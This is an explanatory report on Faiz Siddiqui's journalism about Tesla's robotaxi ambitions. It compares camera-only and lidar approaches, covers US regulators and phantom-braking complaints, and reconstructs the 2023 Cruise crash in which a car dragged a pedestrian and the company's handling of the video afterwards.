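# Faiz Siddiqui's Reporting on Tesla's Robotaxi Plans and the Self-Driving Industry

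## Who Faiz Siddiqui is and what his robotaxi reporting covers

Faiz Siddiqui is an American journalist who covered Tesla, Uber and self-driving cars for The Washington Post. He also wrote *Hubris Maximus: The Shattering of Elon Musk*, a book about Tesla's chief executive that came out in April 2025. Much of his work concerns Musk's promise, repeated to customers and investors for about a decade, that Teslas will soon drive themselves and earn money as robotaxis, carrying paying passengers with no human driving. Siddiqui reported on the engineering problems, crashes and regulators that stood in the way. He also covered two rivals that took different approaches, Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary).

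### From the Metro to Musk

Siddiqui grew up outside Cincinnati, studied journalism at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and joined the Post as an intern in 2015. He then spent nearly four years covering transportation for its Local section, where the big story was Washington's Metro and its attempt to recover from a fatal smoke incident at L'Enfant Plaza station. His editors recalled in a staff announcement, reprinted by the business journalism trade site Talking Biz News, that he found documents when Metro officials would not answer his questions about safety. He also broke the story that a pastor notorious for burning Korans was driving for Uber with a gun in the car.

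That announcement assigned him to San Francisco from 18 March (2019, judging by the date of his internship) to cover automation and the future of transportation, with Uber, Waymo and Tesla listed first. Over the next few years he focused increasingly on Musk, and in February 2024 the Post moved him to its business investigations team to work on Musk's companies. *Siddiqui joins Washington Post biz investigations team* (Roush, 2024) reprints the editors' memo, which lists his stories on Uber fares and Musk's purchase of Twitter, as well as his then-recent work on flaws in Tesla's driving software. About a year later he moved to covering the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Musk oversaw in the second Trump administration, as Roush noted in *Washington Post tech reporter Siddiqui to cover DOGE*. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, so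 a good part of Siddiqui's reporting on the service predates its launch.

The book draws on all of this. In *Book of the day*, a review for the New Zealand Listener, Finnemore (2025) estimated that almost two-thirds of the book deals with Tesla's growth and its attitude to regulation and safety. He admired the diligent sourcing but complained that the structure is repetitive and only loosely chronological, as if Siddiqui had gathered separate pieces of reporting into overlapping chapters. Anyone using the book as a record of events will therefore need to check dates.

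The Post put teams on this subject, so bylines need checking too, though they don't show outsiders which reporter found what. According to *Elon Musk* by dshr (2023), a blogger hostile to Musk, Siddiqui was one of five journalists credited with the paper's reconstruction of a fatal Autopilot crash. Siddiqui and Trisha Thadani shared the byline on the April 2024 story about a different crash, from 2018, according to dshr (2024), in *Elon Musk*.

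### What he thinks, and what his sources think

Siddiqui mostly leaves the verdicts to other people. The clearest exception is *Musk’s Fury Over a Tesla Investigation Foreshadowed His War on Washington*, a passage from the book that the Post ran shortly before publication. Tesla had long argued that its cars crashed less often on Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, than in normal driving. Siddiqui calls the comparison fundamentally flawed: Tesla meant Autopilot for highways, and highways are easier. A low crash rate per mile may come from the road and owe nothing to the software. (A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on the same kinds of road. Even then it would measure the software together with the human who corrects it.)

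Musk went on to make the same case for Full Self-Driving, or FSD, the more capable system that Tesla sells for city streets. Siddiqui considers these arguments "at best unproven and at worst reckless", because they encouraged drivers to treat a convenience as a lifesaver. Calling them "unproven" leaves open the possibility that the software could turn out to be safer than human drivers.

He was milder in Nebraska Public Media's *UNL graduate publishes book about Elon Musk’s life and career* (2025), an interview from the day the book came out. He said Tesla had bet on a form of self-driving technology that rival carmakers had not embraced, and that the bet could be "a major coup" or "drag the company down". He declined to guess what Musk would do next, since nobody in January 2022 had foreseen the purchase of Twitter.

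Siddiqui reports that Musk made a moral argument for deploying autonomy at a 2022 event. Musk argued that once you believe adding autonomy reduces injury and death, you are obliged to deploy it, even though people will sue you, because those it saves will never know and those it hurts will. Siddiqui objects that Musk had not shown that the software reduces injury and death. Someone could accept Musk's ethics and still want better data before the software is deployed.

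It is sometimes hard to tell whether Siddiqui is giving his own opinion or a source's. He describes how unimpressed Robert Sumwalt was by Musk's case for Autopilot, then immediately writes that there wasn't enough evidence that it saved lives. Sumwalt then headed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The statement about evidence could be Sumwalt's view, Siddiqui's or both. Jeff Bezos, who bought the Post in 2013, also founded Amazon, which in 2020 bought Zoox, a robotaxi developer that competes with Tesla.

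### Who is driving

Engineers rate automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, which this report calls driver assistance, software steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible for the car. At Level 4, driverless operation, software does all the driving within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and never needs a human to take over. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain".

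Autopilot and the supervised version of FSD are both Level 2. As Siddiqui describes them, Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead, and can change lanes along a route, while FSD also handles turns, red lights, stop signs and turn-by-turn directions. An FSD car crossing a city is driving itself in the everyday sense, but it is Level 2 because the person in the driver's seat has to catch its mistakes.

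That job is harder than it sounds. As an invented example, suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would see roughly one a year and would reasonably come to trust the car. A million such cars would make 1.2 million dangerous errors a year, and each would need an alert human. Krikorian (2026) argues in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an Atlantic article about the author's own accident, that near-perfect performance wears down a driver's vigilance, and that the data Tesla logs often help to place legal responsibility on the driver. Tangermann noted in *Elon Musk Lost It on a Call With the Government* that the federal safety regulator has also warned that FSD can lull people into a false sense of security.

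At Level 4 there is no human driver, so responsibility for the driving falls mainly on the company that built or runs the system, though state laws differ on the details. Moving from Level 2 to Level 4 therefore changes who is responsible for errors as well as improving the software. A company can also operate somewhere between the two. When Tesla opened its Austin service, for example, it monitored the cars remotely and put an employee in the passenger seat, Fortune (2025) reported.

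### What the sensors measure

Cameras capture colour, lettering, lane markings and the state of traffic signals, but a flat image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to infer depth from cues such as apparent size, motion and the differences between overlapping views. Cameras also depend on contrast. In a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a tractor-trailer. Siddiqui repeats Tesla's explanation that the system had failed to distinguish the trailer from the bright sky behind it. That car also had radar, so the crash does not settle whether cameras alone are enough.

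Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the reflections. The delay gives the distance to an object, and the shift in frequency gives its speed toward or away from the car. Radar works in darkness and performs well in fog, but its picture is coarse, and a stopped truck can be hard to distinguish from a bridge or a road sign.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. Repeating this many times a second produces a three-dimensional map of points around the car. Lidar cannot read the colour of a traffic light, works less well in heavy rain or fog, and was expensive for years. Waymo and Cruise put cameras, radar and lidar on their cars, while Tesla settled on cameras alone, a choice engineers still dispute.

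### What regulators can and cannot do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. It writes equipment standards, collects crash reports, opens defect investigations and can force a recall. It does not license drivers or taxi services, and it does not approve cars before sale, because American law lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. It therefore usually acts after something has gone wrong. In August 2021 it opened a formal investigation of Autopilot that covered 765,000 vehicles, nearly every Tesla sold in the country since the 2014 model year. The agency had by then counted 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, according to a news report quoted in *Autonowashing* (dshr, 2021).

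No federal standard sets out how safe driving software must be. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxi plan attracts federal safety scrutiny* (2025) pointed out a month before the Austin launch that this leaves companies to decide what they disclose about the safety of their technology, beyond the crashes they must report. NHTSA has more authority over cars that lack a steering wheel or pedals, because some equipment standards assumed a human would use them. An October 2025 Post story, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Doubles Down in Fight with Sean Duffy* (2025), listed the agency among the hurdles Musk acknowledged.

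The NTSB, Sumwalt's agency, is a separate body that works out why crashes happen and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall or fine anyone. Sumwalt told Siddiqui he felt that Musk lumped the two agencies together.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can keep a driverless car off the state's public roads, which NHTSA cannot do. Companies need DMV permits, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, then to deploy. The DMV can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023, but it cannot order a recall, and a company that wants to charge fares also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV's permits do not cover Level 2 systems, so Tesla could sell FSD to Californians without one as long as a human stayed behind the wheel. This also led to Cybercabs with human drivers, although Tesla designed the two-seater to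 have no steering wheel or pedals. In February 2026, *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (dshr, 2026) described three encounters with a Cybercab in California, and each time the car had a full set of controls and a person using them. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs without those controls on the streets of Austin in September.

### Two ways to build a robotaxi business

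Siddiqui describes Tesla as unique in pursuing autonomy through privately owned cars. Google and Uber envisioned company-controlled fleets of self-driving cars. Officials in Washington were drafting rules for small, closely regulated trials and were largely unprepared when Tesla began adding features resembling autonomy to customers' cars in late 2014.

Tesla's approach is commercially attractive because customers pay for the car and again for the software, and the fleet supplies driving data from everywhere its cars are driven. If the software ever becomes good enough, an update could also make millions of vehicles driverless at once. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in October 2026, although Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that the figure includes people who bought the software outright. But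 a driverless update would have to work with the hardware those cars already have, and on nearly any road their owners choose.

Waymo and Cruise accepted much higher costs per car and a much smaller territory. One city at a time, they mapped a service area, fitted a small fleet with costly sensors, tested with safety drivers and then removed the drivers. Waymo has carried paying customers around San Francisco since August 2023, according to Fortune (2025). The Autopian's *Former Waymo Head Doesn’t Think Tesla Is Close To Ready* listed Waymo's services in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and noted that Musk had yet to keep his decade-old promise that owners would earn money from their cars. But General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, a little over a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

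Tesla's and Waymo's approaches have since become more alike. Instead of an overnight update that works everywhere, Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only by adding those cars to its own robotaxi fleet inside mapped zones, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

### What the reporting rests on

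Siddiqui bases his findings on interviews and insider accounts, crash and regulatory records, and how the services perform on the road. The book passage about Walter Huang combines the first two kinds of evidence. Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a concrete highway median in California at about 71 miles per hour.

Siddiqui reconstructs the drive largely from the NTSB's files. They show that the car followed a worn lane line into the gap before the median and sped up from 62 miles per hour, because it had no traffic ahead and Huang had set it to 75. He had a game running on his phone and did not respond to the car's warnings. Records like these can establish what one car did, second by second, but not a failure rate, since they cover only crashes and leave out uneventful trips. They also depend on the manufacturer, as the NTSB could not retrieve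 or decode Tesla's data without Tesla's help. This was still true in 2026, after a Tesla making a left turn killed a teacher in Batavia. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data showed driver assistance engaged and that Tesla held the video.

The best-known scene in the passage, a phone call between Sumwalt and Musk, rests instead on the memories of Sumwalt and his managing director, Dennis Jones, who listened on speakerphone. Tesla had publicly blamed Huang while the investigation was still open, which broke the NTSB's rules for companies that take part. Sumwalt called to remove Tesla from the case, and by the two men's account, Musk argued for 27 minutes, threatened to sue and hung up. Two named witnesses are good support for what Musk said, but both were on the government's side of the call. Tesla maintained that it had chosen to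 withdraw, and complained that the agency cared more about headlines than safety. Interviews can reveal what people knew and why they acted, which data logs don't record, but they are weak evidence of how often a car makes mistakes.

Performance on the road is the most direct check on a promise. Anyone can see whether a service exists, where it runs and whether an employee is in the car. Safety takes far longer to establish because traffic deaths are rare. Americans die in traffic at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, and 50 robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would need 40 years to cover 100 million miles.

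## Cameras versus lidar: expert interviews and accounts from inside Tesla

In 2019 Tesla had no driverless service to measure, so reporters judging its plans had to interview people. That July the Post published a long article about Musk's promise that a software update, due as soon as that year, would let hundreds of thousands of Teslas drive themselves through cities without lidar. Siddiqui was covering Tesla by then and may have written the article, but the syndicated copy, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla races to deliver fully self-driving cars as soon as this year*, carries no byline, so it is safest to credit the Post.

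### The 2019 interviews

The Post spoke with a dozen transportation officials and executives, including current and former regulators, car-industry executives, safety group leaders and people at companies developing rival self-driving cars. They expected crashes, lawsuits and confusion. They said Tesla's "full self-driving" would fall short of the industry's definition of autonomy, because at first a human would have to stay ready to intervene. A former senior NHTSA official, speaking anonymously, worried that deaths in Teslas would provoke policymakers into a "knee-jerk reaction" that would hurt more careful manufacturers. Another former federal official feared that one company's mistakes would delay a technology that could save up to 40,000 lives a year.

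Most of the interviews and accounts are about haste. The Post reported that most developers considered lidar necessary, but none of the people it quoted explained why a car without lidar would fail. The concern with the most data behind it was about drivers. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of 2,000 people, roughly half thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, and 6 percent thought it safe to nap. Tesla objected that the respondents were not representative of its owners. That is a fair point about how owners behave, but it does little to rebut the charge that the name "Autopilot" misleads people.

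Tesla's main reply was that it had better data than anyone else. Hundreds of thousands of customers' cars ran its software in "shadow mode", in which the software works out what it would do while a human drives. Tesla told California regulators that this reduced its need for the kind of testing Waymo did. It reported no autonomous test driving on the state's public roads in 2018, while Waymo reported 1.2 million miles.

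Shadow mode is a good way to find disagreements between software and drivers. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, Tesla can record the disagreement and train on it. But the recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked, because the car behind never had to react. Tesla also declined to release data detailed enough for outsiders to check its safety claims.

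At that point Tesla still used radar as well as cameras. Its executives said the cars combined the two to judge depth, so the 2019 dispute was over whether a car with both also needed lidar.

### How Tesla gave up radar

Siddiqui investigated what happened next in "How Elon Musk knocked Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' off course" (March 2023), which Autoblog credits to him. According to CarExpert's summary, Musk singled out radar as a part Tesla could remove to cut costs. He argued that eight cameras were enough and that the cars did not need sensor fusion, which combines readings from different kinds of sensor into one picture.

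Some engineers were aghast at Musk's plan to drop radar. They expected the cars to make basic errors whenever raindrops or bright sunlight interfered with a camera, and they asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it. Musk overruled them. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was dropping radar from new cars, and soon afterwards began disabling it in cars already on the road.

Siddiqui reported that the result was "an uptick in crashes, near misses and other embarrassing mistakes". InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* quotes him attributing this to interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, so not all of his sources were insiders. WhichCar's *Tesla* left out the officials and other experts, describing the sources as nearly a dozen former employees and test drivers.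 Autoblog wrote, without attribution, that the change had led to more crashes.

John Bernal, a former test operator in Tesla's Autopilot department, said on the record that Musk kept tweeting that Tesla was almost there while "internally, we're nowhere close". Tesla had fired him in February 2022, reportedly alleging that he misused its technology by posting videos of FSD. An anonymous former Autopilot engineer said they had known that releasing the software on the streets would be unsafe.

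These people blamed the removal of radar, but they also described a breakneck pace of development, a culture in which Tesla got rid of those who went against Musk, and software released before it was ready. Dozens of engineers had also moved to help at Twitter, though too late to explain anything that went wrong in 2021. If all of this was true, nobody could tell from interviews how much of the trouble came from removing radar.

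In remarks quoted by Futurism, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Siddiqui that removing radar was "not the sole reason" for Tesla's trouble but was a big part of it, because radar had helped the cars detect objects ahead.

Musk had an engineering argument as well as a financial one. According to InsideEVs, he was frustrated with the quality of Tesla's existing radar and thought a high-resolution unit would improve the system. He could believe that a good radar helps and also that a poor one does more harm than good. InsideEVs also relayed reports that Tesla was fitting a new high-resolution radar to cars with its latest computer. Miller writes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Tesla began feeding data from this radar into its driving software in late 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that the Cybercab has no radar, or with Tesla's continued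 insistence on cameras. The presence of a radar unit in some cars is also not evidence that the software uses it to drive.

### Counting phantom braking

The best figures on this subject come from complaints about phantom braking, in which a car slows suddenly for a hazard that isn't there. Marlin Myers, a Model Y owner in Pennsylvania, told the Post that his car had done this about eight times since June 2021, slowing from around 70 miles per hour to 40. *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe*, a February 2022 Post story available without a byline from The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives NHTSA's complaint totals for three successive periods. The monthly rates below are calculated from those totals.

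| Period | Complaints | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months to about the end of October 2021 | 34 | 1.5 |
| The next three months | 107 | 36 |
| Two weeks after a Post article in early February 2022 | about 250 | about 540 |

The complaint rate rose about 23-fold between the first period and the second. Tesla had begun selling cars without radar in May 2021, but the increase isn't a reliable measure of that change's effect, because publicity can evidently move these figures by an order of magnitude while the cars stay the same. In the last row, complaints rose another 15-fold within weeks, most likely because owners had read the Post's article and learned where to complain.

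That article cannot explain the November rise, which came before it. But the rise began days after Tesla recalled its FSD software over a glitch that could cause phantom braking. The glitch may have caused some of the incidents, and news of the recall may have prompted people to report them. However, The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Looking Into Tesla Vehicles Over 'Phantom Braking'* (2022) reports that complaints became more frequent after Tesla withdrew the faulty version, 10.3, and returned cars to an earlier one. Myers's trouble also started months before 10.3 came out. The faulty update therefore probably doesn't account for all the complaints.

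Fleet growth also increases complaints, even if each car behaves as before. But it can't account for much of the 23-fold increase, because doubling the fleet would only double the complaints.

Some of the evidence points to cameras as the cause. Tesla drew far more phantom-braking complaints than other carmakers whose driver-assistance systems relied largely on radar. About a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways when, for example, a truck was approaching in the distance, as one would expect if the system misjudged how far away things were. But radar can also cause false alarms, and Tesla owners may use driver assistance more than other drivers do.

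NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022. Its *ODI Resume* (2022) covers an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years and counts 354 complaints over nine months. The agency does not verify owners' complaints. The document lists no crashes and does not mention radar. A better test would count false braking per mile in cars of the same model with and without working radar, running the same software in the same months. Tesla would have had the data for at least part of 2021, before it disabled the older cars' radar.

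WhichCar points out that the Model Y received the highest safety-assist score, 98 percent, that the Australian testing body ANCAP gave in 2022, and that all Subarus and some Kias also used only cameras. This is good evidence that cameras can support driver assistance. It is much weaker evidence about phantom braking, because a car can stop for every target on a test track and still brake for nothing on an empty highway. The score also doesn't show that the car can drive itself, because it measures how well the car assists a driver.

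### Sixty metres away

If a lidar pulse bounces off a pedestrian in the road ahead and returns after 400 nanoseconds, the pedestrian is 60 metres away. The car can calculate this distance without identifying the object as a person.

A camera system has to infer the distance to an object, and one cue is size. An adult 1.8 metres tall at 60 metres fills as much of the image as a child 1.2 metres tall at 40 metres, so the software has to recognise whether it is an adult or a child. Another cue is the small shift in an object's position between two cameras. The distance is *fB/d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *d* is the shift. If two cameras were 20 centimetres apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the shift at 60 metres would be 6.7 pixels, and an error of one pixel would put a pedestrian at either 52 or 71 metres. The error grows with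 the square of the distance, so at 15 metres the same one-pixel mistake would change the estimate by only about half a metre.

Software can also compare successive frames as the car moves, but this takes time. Miller gives the example of a car cresting a hill with a stopped vehicle on the other side. Lidar measures the gap as soon as it has a clear line to the vehicle, while a camera system may need several frames. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels three metres every tenth of a second.

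Cameras may still be adequate despite these limits. A neural network can combine all these cues and learn from millions of examples, and Miller reports Tesla's estimate that its cars can pick out other vehicles about 250 metres ahead. Human drivers don't know distances to the nearest metre either. In practice, whether cameras are adequate depends on how often the network's inferences are badly wrong, which can't be determined from geometry alone.

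### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla made its case against lidar at an investor event in April 2019, where Musk called the technology "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, called it a crutch that gave a false sense of progress. He told the audience that they had driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes. He argued that people had built the roads for human vision, with the information in signs, signals and markings, and that a car that could not understand those would not get far, whatever other equipment it carried.

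Cost was a strong argument against lidar at the time. By Miller's figures, a Waymo in 2019 might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. But lidar has become much cheaper. A unit cost upwards of $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 its counterparts cost around $500 in volume. Industry projections put the added cost of a full set of sensors with several lidars at $2,000 to $3,000 per car by 2030. If those projections hold, cost will no longer be much of a reason to leave lidar out of a robotaxi.

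The argument from scale has held up better. Cheap hardware let Tesla put cameras in every car it sold, and by 2019 it had over a billion miles from cars with Autopilot, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. A fleet that size encounters rare events more often. But a human was supervising Tesla's miles, and Waymo has since focused its criticism on that.

Sensors can also disagree. Radar might detect a stationary object, for example, where the cameras show open road running under a bridge. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a hazard will have the false alarms of both, while one that brakes only when they agree will miss any hazard that either sensor misses. Musk's claim that removing radar meant fewer confusing signals is a reasonable description of a system that combines sensors crudely. A better system would weigh each reading by how reliable that sensor is in the current conditions,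 which is more work but is roughly what Waymo claims to do.

### Waymo's reply

Hypothetically, if cameras and lidar each miss one hazard in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only once in 10,000. The real benefit of this redundancy is smaller because heavy rain or fog can make both fail at once, which is a reason to carry radar too.

Musk has made a similar point against Waymo, saying in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk takes another shot at Waymo’s capabilities stemming from LiDAR* that lidar works badly in snow, rain or dust because the particles scatter its light. They do scatter it, but Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* (2026) describes a talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, showed lidar identifying a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm when almost nothing was visible in the camera images. One well-chosen example does not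 give a failure rate, but it does show that the two kinds of sensor don't always fail together.

Glare and darkness are harder for Tesla to dismiss. NHTSA has been investigating FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust since October 2024. Teslarati reports that Musk's answer on glare is "photon counting", by which he means that the software works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that ordinary processing throws away, but not detail from light that never reached the sensor.

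In October 2026 Musk described a limit of this kind. Tesla had just extended its Austin robotaxi hours from 10pm to 11pm, still an hour earlier than the closing time at launch, and he said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, takes this as an argument for lidar, which supplies its own light and does not depend on contrast. That seems right for most objects, but kittens are hard for lidar to detect too. If the beams are a tenth of a degree apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 60 metres, and only one or two might hit the animal.

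Musk's latest reply came nine days later, when he called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoted an update meant to detect animals in difficult conditions at night, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026). A lidar car hitting an animal shows that good sensors don't guarantee good driving, but not that cameras would have done better.

In the August 2026 talk, Dolgov conceded that people drive with just their eyes. He said cameras are "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wants to roughly match human drivers or build an assistance product, as transcribed in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). But he argued that if a company is aiming for "strongly superhuman" safety, weak sensing makes safety improvements level off too early.

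For example, a camera-only car might match human drivers at 100 crashes over some distance, with 90 caused by bad decisions and 10 by hazards the cameras could not make out. Software that eliminated 99 percent of the bad decisions would still leave about 11 crashes, and better decisions alone could not bring the total below 10.

The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how many crashes belong in the second group. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave some evidence in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. But better visibility doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. A camera-only car can also slow down or stay off the road when it can't see well, which reduces its speed and hours of service more than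 its safety. Tesla's early closing time in Austin looks like an example.

### The "false summit"

Thirumalai was promoting Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post in which the company argues that cameras "aren't enough". The post's best-known phrase, "a false summit", refers separately to the attempt to reach full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system. That criticism would apply equally to a Level 2 car with or without lidar. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reads the phrase as a description of Tesla's approach, and it is hard to read it any other way.

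Waymo argues that a human in the car hides the hardest problems. A careful driver takes over early, so the company never learns what its software would have done in the next five seconds. Driving with nobody to take over exposes those cases. Shadow mode has the same weakness as supervised driving, though Tesla can reduce it by simulating what would have followed. Waymo's own years of using safety drivers suggest that supervised miles are useful, but its narrower claim that they can't be the final test is much easier to defend. Tesla has in effect accepted that claim by running some cars in Austin without anyone at the wheel.

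Waymo has recorded more than 200 million driverless miles, compared with 380,000 that Tesla had confirmed by the summer of 2026. Like the complaint figures, which don't isolate the effect of removing radar, this difference doesn't isolate the value of lidar. Waymo also uses detailed maps and a separate system that checks each planned movement before the car makes it. Its own researchers have explored driving with cameras alone. EMMA, an experimental Waymo model described by Contrary Research, turns camera images directly into driving decisions without lidar or radar, but as of June 2025 Waymo had not said whether it would ever put EMMA in its cars.

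### What insiders and rivals could know

The former Tesla employees who spoke to Siddiqui were well placed to report that engineers objected to losing radar, what those engineers predicted and who overruled them. Fear of retribution is a believable reason for anonymity, but anonymity leaves readers unable to tell whether a source worked on radar or left on bad terms. Former employees who agree to talk to a reporter are also likely to be unhappier than those who don't.

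The investigation gives much stronger evidence for its account of the decision than for the size of the harm. A test driver knows what happened in a few cars, but showing that crashes increased across the fleet would require crash rates from before and after the change. Tesla was best placed to supply those rates. It disbanded its public relations department in 2020 and did not respond when the Post asked about phantom braking in 2022.

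The competitors whom the Post interviewed in 2019 stood to gain from rules that slowed Tesla down. Waymo stands to gain now if regulators come to expect lidar, maps and years of driverless testing, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends favor its head start. These interests are a reason to separate what a rival has observed from what it predicts. Waymo can show a recording of what its lidar detected in a dust storm. Its view that cameras will never get far beyond human safety is a forecast about other companies' software, and building good lidar gives it only limited insight into that software. Musk also made a forecast about his rivals in April 2019, when he said they were all going to dump lidar, but Waymo still uses it more than seven years later.

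## Crash records and regulators: Cruise, Tesla and Zoox

Although it had lidar, radar and cameras, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors gave up on robotaxis 14 months later. The argument over Tesla's radar relies largely on former employees' memories, but this crash left detailed records. The most useful is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel to the boards of Cruise and GM, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Cruise (2024) filed it with California's Public Utilities Commission.

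It is unclear which of the Post's stories about the crash, if any, Siddiqui wrote. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 726* lists Gerrit De Vynck as the author of the one about Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian, and puts the payment at $8 million to $12 million. Siddiqui's work on Tesla's crash data is much better documented.

### Twelve seconds on Fifth Street

The woman had entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market streets against the signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. A human driver in a Nissan set off the crash by hitting her there without braking, which threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan driver left the scene. The times below come from Exponent's reconstruction and are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

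| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at about 18 mph |
| 0.8 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise software starts to brake and steer |
| Impact | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 seconds after | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off with her underneath |
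| 5.8 seconds after | A mismatch between the wheels triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it listed the software's earlier failure to predict that she might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with a collision between them. Even if the car had reacted as soon as the Nissan hit her, it might not have stopped in time.

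The car's next action is much harder to excuse. After a collision, the software worked out where the impact was from its tracking data in the last instant before contact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that the system relied on for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

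That mattered because Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over in the outermost lane after this kind of side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed where it was, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The car set off to find a better place to stop and reached 7.7 mph (the DMV puts it at 7). According to Quinn Emanuel, it could have gone on for as much as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

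Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mission Local at the time that the car "did not know it was on top of a pedestrian". He was right in that the software did not classify or track her after the impact, although her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout. But recognising her as a person would not have been enough. Exponent found that the software responded in the same way to a collision with any object that was not a vehicle, so the flaw was partly in the response Cruise had programmed.

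The camera view complicates the argument over sensors. Here the lidar was blocked and a camera was not, so having several kinds of sensor did give the car information it needed, but the software didn't use it. Koopman made the general point to Mission Local that "you get safety by having good engineering".

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, asked in the same article whether the car or a remote operator had decided to pull over. Exponent's analysis showed that the car had. She also said the Cruise car had caused most of the woman's injuries. That is less certain, as the DMV said only that the second movement may have caused further injury.

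Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and the public copy of its analysis is partly redacted. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's wider safety systems or culture. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) examines the safety engineering that the two firms did not cover. He attributes Cruise's troubles to both the crash and the company's handling of the aftermath.

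### Who saw which video

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second recording showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car alone, and executives became preoccupied with correcting them. They showed reporters a slowed-down excerpt over screen-sharing. Quinn Emanuel says the excerpt ended just before the Cruise car hit her, but the San Francisco Chronicle, whose reporters watched it, wrote that it ended just after. Either way, it left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging on the first night.

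At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths, and that he believed the woman had been underneath. Staff received a complete 45-second recording at 6:28 a.m., and more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day. The company still kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, quoting Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, who had heard about it from first responders.

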